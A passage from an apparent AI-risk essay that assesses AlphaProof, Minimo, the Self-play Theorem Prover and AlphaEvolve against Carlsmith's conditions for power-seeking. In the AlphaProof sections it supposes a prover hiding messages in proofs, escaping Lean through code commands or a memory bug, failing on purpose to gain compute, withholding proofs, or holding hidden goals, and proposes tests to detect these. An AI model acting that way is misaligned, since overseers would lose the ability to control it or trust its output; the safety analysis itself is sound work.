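The first term, Q, is high when the proof looks close to completion. It equals 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the estimated number of tactics still needed, including this one. Q is 1 if the tactic is expected to finish the proof, about 0.90 if n is 11, and about 0.61 if n is 51. The second term depends on π, the probability the network gives to the tactic, and on N, the number of times the search has already tried it. This term shrinks as N grows, so the search eventually tries tactics it has neglected. The settings c and τ control the balance between the two terms.

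When a proof splits into several parts that all need proving, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q and so favours the part that looks hardest. This makes sense because the whole proof fails if that part fails.

During training, each attempt was limited to 16,000 rounds of search. Each round followed one path down the tree and extended it. This search was tiny compared with the blind search described earlier. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems in 300 rounds.

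For the hardest problems, the team added another period of training specific to each problem. Gemini writes variants of the target theorem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, then writes more variants based on the promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands of related problems. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these and on the target itself, using the same reinforcement learning as before.

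### Results up to 2024 and since

The team tested AlphaProof on 258 problems from past Olympiads, none of them in geometry. It solved 33.2% with an average of two TPU minutes per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU days per problem of practice on variants, which is 360,000 times as much computing. At the larger budget, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

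At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, each after two to three days of practice on variants. One was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

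Gemini had a larger part in this than the headline suggests. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread for Lean users opened by Wieser (2025), one user wondered how the proof of the second problem arrived at its answer, that (1, 1) is the only pair of numbers with the required property. The answer came from Gemini, which generated 500 candidates for each problem that needed an answer. AlphaProof first tried to refute the wrong candidates, and it refuted 99% of them on the first problem but only 7% on the sixth. It then tried to prove those that remained.

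These results are now dated. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later Lean systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, and another that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. AlphaProof had solved 56.1% of a set of older Putnam problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compares AI's Olympiad results to starting an ambitious undergraduate course, and the results on the ten research questions of February 2026 to finishing graduate school. AlphaProof Nexus, a later framework, uses language models to generate its proofs.

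### Capability, planning and actions

AlphaProof does not meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability. It was not better than the best human contestants, and skill at competition problems gives nobody much power. Its proofs would have been of little value to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Hubert and colleagues write that such problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics often requires new ones. But AlphaProof's limits are a poor reason for confidence in specialised provers generally, since later ones are much stronger, so the other conditions matter more.

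AlphaProof clearly meets the planning condition because it contains a literal planning algorithm. It tries sequences of tactics, predicts how far each leaves it from a finished proof and picks the most promising. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of Carlsmith's report, a system can count as a planner even without such an algorithm.

From outside, AlphaProof looks like a tool, since people give it a formal statement and get back a proof, a disproof or nothing. Each of its actions is a line of text that Lean runs as a tactic. These actions are less confined than moves in chess, because Lean is also a programming language whose code can run commands on the computer that executes it. The team limited how long a tactic could run and how large its numbers could grow, and rejected tactics that left gaps in the proof. These limits keep the system stable and its proofs correct, but a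 security barrier would also have to control which files and network connections a tactic can reach.

Training doesn't reward AlphaProof for using commands of this kind. AlphaProof would still lose a point for a tactic that opened a network connection but did nothing for the proof. If two tactics lead to the same state, the search keeps the one that is shorter and quicker to run, which also selects against tactics with extra commands hidden in them.

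AlphaProof could also affect the world through the people who read its proofs. The proofs have plenty of room for the kind of hidden message that Christiano worried about. In the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, one proof uses "and" as a variable name and another writes 1 as "01". These oddities probably mean nothing and survive because the score doesn't penalise them.

### Knowledge, goals and memory

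Strategic awareness is harder to assess. AlphaProof's training text contained public code, which is full of file names, network addresses and programmers' comments. Mathematical writing includes exercises about people, money and trains. Hubert and colleagues also mention a "broad web corpus" when explaining how they kept test problems out of the training data. The network may therefore have learned some facts about computers and people.

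Nobody can ask AlphaProof Carlsmith's test questions in the usual way, because it takes Lean states as input and outputs tactics. It might still hold some of the relevant facts, but it would also have to plan with them. Its search plans using only Lean states and estimates of the number of tactics left, and neither includes any information about the computer, its owners or its power supply.

AlphaProof's goal, as its training defines it, does not extend beyond the current theorem. An attempt ends when AlphaProof proves or disproves the statement or runs out of budget, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. Each step lowers the score by one point, so AlphaProof gains nothing by prolonging an attempt.

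One feature of the training resembles a reward for gaining resources. When AlphaProof fails at a problem, the scheduling program increases the search budget for the next attempt, by 17% for each recent failure up to a limit. A system seeking more computing power could fail on purpose, but training does not reinforce this because the software discards failed attempts before it updates the network. The scheduler also gives low priority to problems that AlphaProof keeps failing to solve.

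In an ordinary search, the network's parameters stay fixed and no notes carry over from one theorem to the next. The parameters change only during training, which includes practice on variants, when a copy of the network learns from its own proofs for days. One participant in Wieser's thread thought that doing the same with large language models would be a step towards continuous learning, in which a model goes on changing while people use it. Even in AlphaProof, the network learns from the wording of its earlier proofs as well as their logic, so a habit such as naming a variable "and", or in principle a message, could pass from one attempt to later ones.

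### Goals in Lean and goals about the world

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking applies to a system that searches for proofs only if the system connects its goal with the outside world. Without that connection, the argument gives no reason to expect the system to try to get more computing power or stay switched on, even if doing so would help it find proofs.

Suppose AlphaProof's operators are about to switch it off halfway through a proof. The Lean state contains the same hypotheses and goals as it would if they were leaving it running, so the network receives the same text and gives each tactic the same probability. It therefore cannot change its choice of tactic to prevent the shutdown, however strongly training has pushed it towards finishing proofs.

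The search doesn't change this. It compares future Lean states by how close they are to a finished proof, and a larger search compares more of them. Reinforcement learning makes the network better at suggesting useful tactics and judging how much of the proof remains. A larger search and reinforcement learning both make AlphaProof more goal-directed, in the sense that it can find proofs from more starting points and around more obstacles. But the obstacles are all mathematical, such as a missing intermediate result or a case the proof has not covered.

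Hubert and colleagues compare proving in Lean to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. The software can save any state and return to it, so a bad tactic does no lasting damage, and there is no opponent to take advantage of it. An agent in the world, by contrast, has to act before it knows how things will turn out and often cannot undo what it has done. AlphaProof gets no practice at acting under these conditions, or at dealing with people who might interfere with its plans.

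### Reasons for doubt

The argument about shutdown depends on the Lean state containing no information about the outside world, which is only approximately true. For example, the team set a time limit on each tactic, measured by an ordinary clock. A tactic close to the limit might succeed on a fast machine and fail on a busy one, so its result carries some information about the hardware. A tactic that ran other code might also bring outside information into the proof. AlphaProof's separation from the outside world therefore depends on engineering and could fail, though neither example makes it strategically aware.

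Lean is also ordinary software. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that an AI agent searching for faults found a memory error in the program that runs Lean code, which affected every version of Lean up to that time. A prover could trigger such an error by accident without understanding people. To exploit it deliberately, the prover would need to know about the system outside Lean and have some reason to access it.

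The most serious doubt is that AlphaProof may have learned to pursue something other than the training score Hubert and colleagues describe, something that happened to go with a high score. Nobody can rule this out by reading the design. Inspecting a sample of proofs would not settle it either, because in the Alignment Newsletter's summary, a system counts as misaligned in Carlsmith's sense even if it seeks power in unintended ways on only some inputs. Still, something has to produce a hidden goal, and AlphaProof's training rewarded no action outside Lean, whereas a general agent that works with files, money and people often scores better by gaining more control over them.

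AlphaProof also offers a little evidence on the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky about whether mathematical ability brings other abilities with it. Its skill was uneven even within competition mathematics, where it did poorly in combinatorics. This weakly supports Ngo's view. But the translator was also worst at combinatorics, where it got 33.3% of Olympiad problems right, so AlphaProof may have had worse material to learn from there.

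### What would count as evidence

Each action AlphaProof takes is a line of text, so developers could search its records for tactics that read files, start programs or contact other computers. A single case might be an accident, left over from the code it read in its first stage of training. It would be much more worrying if such tactics kept appearing, returned information and made later attempts more successful.

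Withholding proofs would be harder to spot. Developers could give AlphaProof the same theorem twice, once with neutral names and once with names suggesting that the proof would help to secure a computer. If it regularly proved the first version and failed on the second, the names would be affecting its behaviour. Networks trained on text can be sensitive to names for mundane reasons, so the developers would need to look inside the network. They could check whether it represented computers or operators, and whether altering that representation changed its choice of tactics.

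A prover that exploited a fault in Lean would have found a way to score without doing the task, but it could do this with no knowledge of the world and no aim beyond the theorem. Rute (2025) said on a Lean forum that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. However, a participant in a bet on the subject, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, thinks it possible that models have already learned to do so in training.

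Hubert and colleagues' Nature paper reports no case of AlphaProof acting outside Lean, and the Lean users in Wieser's thread mention none. But the paper also reports no test designed to reveal such behaviour and no study of the network's internal representations, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that AlphaProof never acted outside Lean.

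## Systems that pose conjectures and build abstractions

AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove whatever statement it receives. But before mathematicians have a statement to prove, they notice patterns, guess at the general rules behind them and introduce definitions that make the rules easier to express. Researchers have built systems that help with each of these tasks. These systems matter for takeover risk because some of them select what to work on, which people did for AlphaProof.

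### Finding patterns in knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds and used a neural network to look for it.

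They illustrate the method with solid shapes. Suppose a network learns to predict the number of faces of a polyhedron from its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area. It can do this perfectly because, by Euler's formula, the number of faces equals edges minus vertices plus 2. For a cube, that is 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. The researchers then calculate how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each input. Volume and surface area should have no effect, so a mathematician would know to concentrate on vertices and edges.

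The team trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from algebra, using many geometric measurements. The predictions were much better than chance, so the signature had to be related to the geometry. Three measurements mattered most, and all three describe the surface of a very thin tube around the knot. A second network given only these three was almost as accurate.

The network did not supply a formula. The mathematicians found one by defining a new quantity, the natural slope. Imagine a loop around the tube the short way. Someone leaves this loop at a right angle and walks straight ahead along the surface until they meet it again. They have gone once along the length of the tube, minus some number of turns around it, and that number is the natural slope. It need not be whole. The team first conjectured that for every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots,

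|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a curved geometry, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from a special family of braids, and then proved a weaker statement:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

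The new term, inj, is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space gets at its tightest point. Halving the radius makes the bound eight times as large, but in practice the radius is rarely very small. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) gives the full proof and plots signature against slope for knots with up to 16 crossings and for random knots with up to 80.

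The same method also produced a result about symmetry, involving graphs too large for anyone to understand intuitively. The method works only where a computer can generate many examples and the pattern shows up in examples of manageable size.

People did most of the thinking in both cases. They suspected the relation, chose the measurements, invented the natural slope, refuted their own first guess and proved the theorem. The network estimated one function after a few hours of training on a machine with a single graphics processor. Knowing more about knots doesn't give anyone much power, and the network meets neither Carlsmith's planning condition nor his awareness condition.

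### Programs that set their own problems

Computers have been proposing conjectures since the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician rediscovered prime numbers and the fact that every whole number factors uniquely into them. It judged its conjectures by built-in principles and examples, but did not try to prove them. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that both poses conjectures and tries to prove them. Minimo starts with only the axioms of one area of mathematics and a randomly initialised language model.

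A random model would almost never write a meaningful statement, so Minimo uses a second program to work out, at each step, which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement. The model chooses among those. After "0 =", for example, it can choose only something that stands for a number. The resulting statements are well-formed but often false.

Minimo then searches for a proof of each conjecture much as AlphaProof does, guided by the same language model that generated the conjecture. If it finds a proof, it rates the conjecture's difficulty by the probability that the model would have chosen exactly those steps. For example, if the model gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the conjecture counts as hard. After training on the proof, the model might give the same steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The product is then about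 0.5, and the conjecture counts as easy.

The model also trains on the conjectures, each labelled with its difficulty, so that it can write new hard ones when the software prompts it to. The target is a statement that is difficult for the current prover but still provable within its search budget, so the conjectures have to become harder as the prover improves.

Most searches fail, especially early on, but Minimo learns from them. Suppose it tries to prove that n + 0 = n + 1, which is false, and on the way derives n + 0 = n. It then records the attempt as though n + 0 = n had been the goal. Poesia and colleagues obtained hundreds of true conjectures with proofs from failed searches this way. They tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, and it improved in all three. It also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game for Lean. These are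 beginners' exercises, but Minimo trained on no human-written problems or proofs.

The Self-play Theorem Prover applies a similar loop to a large language model already trained on a good deal of mathematics. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) aims to solve a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning for provers, where progress soon stalls because the model finds too few correct proofs to learn from. The model alternates between two roles. As conjecturer, it writes new theorems based on known ones, which *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another prover, describes as just beyond the prover's current ability. As prover, it attempts both the new theorems and the original ones, then trains on the proofs that pass the check.

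*LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes a later system for generating conjectures in Lean, notes that the Self-play Theorem Prover's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems vary. Training can also become unstable because the problems change as the model changes.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies when such a loop can keep making progress. It treats theorems as points in a network and joins two as neighbours if every prover of a given type would prove them with nearly the same probability. If the permitted difference is 0.05, a prover that succeeds 90% of the time on one theorem succeeds at least 85% of the time on its neighbours. Reaching a theorem it proves only 10% of the time would take at least 16 such steps. A conjecturer that moves from neighbour to neighbour can therefore lead a prover gradually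 towards hard theorems. But the framework assumes that a computer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently, which may be the hard part for real mathematics.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to what is worth proving. A long arithmetical identity may be hard to prove but interest no one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simpler reward, given to an agent whenever it reaches a new state. This works well for learning to solve a maze but badly for mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. The paper suggests choosing a natural class of problems and rewarding a system for getting better at solving them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) instead has a program learn how to measure interest.

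### Turning repeated steps into concepts

When an argument recurs, mathematicians usually prove it once as a lemma, or name the object it describes, and refer to that afterwards. Library learning automates this habit. A program solves a set of problems, searches the solutions for recurring fragments, and adds the most useful ones to its library as single steps.

If a fragment of 12 steps appears in 40 proofs, it takes up 480 steps in total. As a lemma it takes up 52, 12 to prove it once and one for each use. The effect on search is much larger. The earlier example of a 20-step proof with 30 options at each step had about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible sequences. If the lemma replaces 12 of those steps, the proof shrinks to 9 steps with 31 options each, which gives about 2.6 × 10¹³ sequences.

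A bad library makes the search harder. Thirty useless lemmas would double the options at every step, making a 20-step search about a million times larger. So the program has to predict which fragments will be useful later, a modest version of the judgment mathematicians use when they choose definitions.

The technique became well known through DreamCoder, a 2020 system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues that writes short computer programs and reuses pieces of its earlier ones. Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman applied the idea to proofs in *Peano* (2022), which introduced the environment that Minimo later used. They gave a learning program algebra problems from the educational website Khan Academy. Existing reinforcement learning methods could not solve the harder problems, but a version of the program that turned parts of its own solutions into reusable steps solved them all. Those steps also gave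 an order for teaching the problems that was close to Khan Academy's.

In 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a far more ambitious programme called Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, to develop an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. The intended system would break a large problem into lemmas and translate between ordinary and formal mathematics. The programme shows that a government considers machine abstraction worth paying for, but it is not evidence that anyone has achieved it at research level, where the definitions that organise a field are far more advanced than school algebra.

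### Choosing problems and having goals

A system that chooses its own problems has arguably taken a step towards agency. Minimo generates its own goals, whereas AlphaProof is given each one, and Poesia and colleagues call Minimo an intrinsically motivated agent. A general agent working on a long project would need much the same skill, since it would have to find intermediate goals that were difficult but achievable.

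Minimo is less independent than this description suggests. Its designers chose its objective, which is to find statements that are hard but provable. Minimo only selects statements that fit this objective and cannot replace it. In arithmetic, it can only make statements about numbers, because the software that rules out meaningless strings also rules out every other subject. It cannot express a goal such as keeping its computer switched on, so it cannot choose one. This restriction is tighter than AlphaProof's, which depends partly on how well engineers have confined Lean.

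Minimo would still benefit from more computing power, since a larger search budget would let it prove more conjectures. But the budget does not appear in the statements it reads or writes, so Minimo, like AlphaProof, cannot plan to increase it.

The case of the Self-play Theorem Prover is less clear. Its language model learned from human text, and people can use Lean to state theorems about software as well as numbers. The model also writes many of the problems it learns from, so a model with a hidden aim could in principle write problems that strengthened that aim. Nobody has reported this, and the clustering of conjectures around a few topics can be explained by the tendency of a model trained on its own output to repeat itself. The clustering does show that a self-made curriculum can drift away from what the designers intended. Designers can watch for this drift because every conjecture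 is written down, and they can compare its subject with those of the theorems the model started from.

The more serious worry is that a developer could use the same kind of loop to train an agent that acts on real computers. Similar methods have already been used outside theorem proving. Poesia and colleagues compare Minimo with AMIGO, an earlier system that set itself challenging but achievable goals in a simple grid world, where a goal was just a place to reach. Other researchers have language models write and solve their own programming problems, and check the answers by running the code. *LeanConjecturer* presents self-made curricula as a possible path to artificial general intelligence "in complex reasoning domains". Its evidence comes from theorem proving, where a checker determines whether each attempt succeeded. Few of the skills on Carlsmith's list have a comparable check, and no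 program can reliably tell a system whether its political strategy was sound, for example.

Abstraction raises a similar question, because people use it in every kind of thinking. An AI that was good at finding useful concepts in general would also be more capable at science, engineering and strategy. But library learning stores different things depending on the material it is given. Library learning on algebra exercises extracts steps for rearranging equations, which would not help an AI persuade people. It might extract concepts valuable to an attacker if it were given thousands of proofs about operating systems. Whether practice in mathematics makes a general model better at abstraction elsewhere is part of the wider question of transfer.

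### The dispute over conceptual invention

Mathematicians disagree about whether AI can invent concepts that matter. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, suggested in his prize lecture that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), who attended the lecture, describe it in *ICM 2026*.

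Some of his colleagues expect theory-building to remain a human task. Tsimerman was sceptical when a reporter put this to him for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He replied that people had first said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could solve contest problems but never do research. But Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal at the same congress, said at a press conference for the prizewinners that he expected mathematicians to keep supplying new theories and frameworks while AI handled technical details. His prediction is rather hard to refute, because he added that mathematicians would redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI got stronger.

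Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, called Tsimerman's forecast irresponsible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct, but objects that they settle questions people had already formulated, using concepts and methods people had already developed. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. On this view, no number of results like Abel's would show that an AI could develop a framework like Galois's.

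Klainerman also doubts that training could produce such a framework. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce some measure of error, and he asks what measure would have led to calculus or the theory of evolution. Models also learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to them.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Natural selection had no measure of success for calculus either, yet it produced brains that invented it. Systems such as Minimo and AlphaProof also learn from their own attempts, as well as or instead of finished texts. But Tsimerman's argument has a gap too, because the barriers AI has already passed were mostly tasks with checkable answers, and there is no comparable check for a good definition. In a lecture at the same congress, which Freiberger and Thomas also report, Terence Tao said that mathematicians ultimately want their work to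 enter the body of theory that the next generation learns, and that AI tools are least suited to optimising this. It may take decades to find out whether a definition is valuable, which is far too slow for a training signal. Library learning avoids this delay by rewarding shorter proofs, but a definition can shorten many proofs without explaining anything.

Klainerman's view has considerable support as a description of AI in 2026. Participants at a Stanford symposium that spring roughly agreed that defining the right concepts was still a human task, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). Schneier on Security's August essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* finds no case of an AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. In September, Li and Litt's *The Mathematician’s Guide to AI* (2026) still listed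 theory-building and finding the right questions among the things models struggle with.

None of this is much help in predicting the next few years, because expert judgments about AI and mathematics have quickly become outdated. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. Two months later, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points.

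*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) discusses tests proposed by two mathematicians that could help settle the matter. Timothy Gowers observed in August that most of AI's successes were counterexamples, which a system can find by drawing on wide knowledge and trying unlikely approaches. He would be more impressed by proofs whose methods were new and surprising but seemed natural in hindsight. Peter Sarnak's test is stricter. A prover would get only a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's as he originally stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to determine whether it is true. The known proof relies on a large body of abstract theory that mathematicians developed later, and Sarnak expects the prover to fail.

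Gamburd argues that, by this standard, even the Navier–Stokes solution OpenAI announced in September 2026 extended a human theory, because the system started from a programme that mathematicians had published. Minimo comes closer to Sarnak's conditions, since it starts from only axioms. But it has so far reached only textbook exercises, and nobody has reported running such a system with the computing power that went into AlphaProof. Its modest results are therefore weak evidence about whether a larger version would develop its own theories.

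The answer matters less for takeover risk than for mathematics. If Tsimerman is right, a system confined to mathematics could become far more capable and still contain no information about people or computers. A general model with the same ability would be more worrying, since it might also find new concepts in AI research. Klainerman argues against runaway self-improvement on the grounds that AI systems do not invent concepts. If he is right, they will depend on people for the ideas behind major advances. Yet a system could do a lot of damage with existing ideas, for example by finding flaws in software. AI training can also become faster without any new conceptual framework. Klainerman himself mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has proposed changes to algorithms used to train its own underlying language model.

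## AlphaEvolve, a discovery tool used to speed up AI training

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Klainerman mentions, began with much the same kind of mathematics as the systems above. It has since found ways to run Google's data centres more efficiently and to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on, in slightly less time. It is therefore a direct test of the third route to harm, in which a tool without its own goals helps people build systems that may have goals.

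### How the search works

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. Both search for a program that produces a solution rather than for the solution itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why, using the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The usual method starts with a random network, adds or removes one line at a time and keeps the changes that help. It often gets stuck at a messy network that no single change improves. A short program can draw the best network, which is highly regular. Most of the messy ones have no short description, so a search through programs tends to avoid them.

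In each round, the software puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt, and a language model proposes an edited version. An evaluator, which is ordinary code supplied by the user, runs the new program and scores it. High-scoring programs are the most likely to be used as examples in the next round. Any nonsense the language model proposes scores badly and is dropped.

FunSearch could evolve one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from a small model trained only on code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system handles hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of proposals. The system used two general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas. When the team replaced the pair with one small model, or removed the evolutionary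 loop, the results got clearly worse.

On hard problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for solutions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

### Results in mathematics

FunSearch became known for finding new cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values and lines wrap around at the edges. The largest cap set on a 3 × 3 grid has four points, but finding the largest becomes very hard as the number of dimensions grows. FunSearch also found better rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible.

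AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Matrices are tables of numbers, and neural networks multiply them constantly. The school method takes 64 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices and 8 for 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 7 are enough for the 2 × 2 case. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a comparable method with fewer, except in special number systems. AlphaEvolve found its method by starting from a standard optimisation program and changing it in 15 steps. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number, so that only exact methods would count.

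The reduction in multiplications grows when a computer repeatedly divides a large matrix into blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows has six levels of blocks, and (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%, often by a small margin. For example, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record had been 592.

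Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, extended this work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short in others. It did best where small changes to a program produced small changes in the program's score. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the language model calls needed to beat one published record cost a few dollars.

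In some experiments, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that worked for every size of a problem. It found a general construction for a question about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved the construction correct, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. Two other constructions led Tao to write papers of his own.

AlphaEvolve still needed a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with it, describes many months of effort to find the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. Deciding what to ask for can take far longer than entering the problem, which may take only hours.

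### Savings in Google's data centres

Google's scheduling software has to decide which machine should run each job. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processors are idle wastes those processors. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

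Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so c = m = 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Machine B has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so c = 0.5, m = 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The job goes to A, where it uses equal shares of the free cores and memory. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on a simulator and then on Google's machines, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's total computing resources on average.

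AlphaEvolve saved training time by speeding up a kernel that multiplies matrices. A kernel is a small program written for a particular chip. The chip cannot hold a large matrix in its fastest memory, so the kernel divides the work into tiles. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the size of the tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

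These two numbers also imply a limit on how much training time a faster kernel could save. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that runs a finished model by 32%. It simplified a circuit in Google's TPU chips too, although standard design software independently made the same simplification.

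A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the next generation of TPUs. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so 1% remains the best available. The companies measured all these savings themselves.

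People outside Google can now use the method. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to other companies, and the open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Mathematical discovery or skill at coding

Almost none of this practical gain came from new mathematics. The faster kernel performs the same operation as before but divides the work differently to suit the chip. It does not use the 48-multiplication method. As published, that method works with complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method would be a poor fit for neural networks, which use ordinary numbers.

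The scheduling rule comes closest to a mathematical discovery, since assigning jobs to machines is a form of bin packing. But AlphaEvolve found it by trial and error on records of Google's workloads, and nobody proved a theorem about it. The 1% saving in training came essentially from general coding ability combined with a reliable way to measure speed. Mathematics was a good place to develop and test the same search.

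Minimo, a narrow system, could not have found the kernel improvement, because it can only write statements in the area of mathematics it was given. AlphaEvolve was able to find it because its language models had learned about chips and programming from human text. AlphaEvolve is therefore less confined than AlphaProof, and its evaluators run the code its models write.

Even so, AlphaEvolve is unlikely to cause harm by acting on its own. Its search ends with a score, and people decide whether to use the result. Google's engineers preferred the scheduling rule to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it. A one-line formula also leaves very little room for the hidden messages that worried Christiano, though a larger program would leave more. The more immediate concern is that AlphaEvolve, working as intended, speeds up the development of other AI systems.

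### How one gain leads to another

How much a 1% saving matters depends on whether it leads to more savings. Suppose a first improvement raises the efficiency of AI training by g. The better models that result help researchers find a second improvement, which is a fraction f of the first. The third is the same fraction of the second, and so on. The total is

g + gf + gf² + gf³ + … = g/(1 − f)

as long as f is less than 1. With g = 1%, the reported saving, the totals are:

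| f | Second gain | Third gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 0.64% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.95% | 0.90% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | no limit |

At f = 0.5, each round adds half as much as the last, and the total gain levels off at twice the original. At f = 1, each round adds as much as the last, and above 1, each round adds more. The size of the first gain does not affect which of these happens. A 10% saving with f = 0.5 levels off at a total of 20%, while a 1% saving with f = 1 keeps adding 1% every round.

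For the kernel alone, f must be close to zero. A model that took 1% less time to train is hardly any better at writing kernels, and the kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time. A high f would require AI to help with many parts of AI research.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers for a rough estimate of f across AI research as a whole. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to their figures, making training 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. They estimate that each point has recently made AI researchers about 9% more productive, so 0.065 points makes them about 0.59% more productive. They also assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency.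 That makes f about 0.59, and the 1% saving would grow to about 2.4%. For f to reach 1, each point would have to make researchers about 15% more productive.

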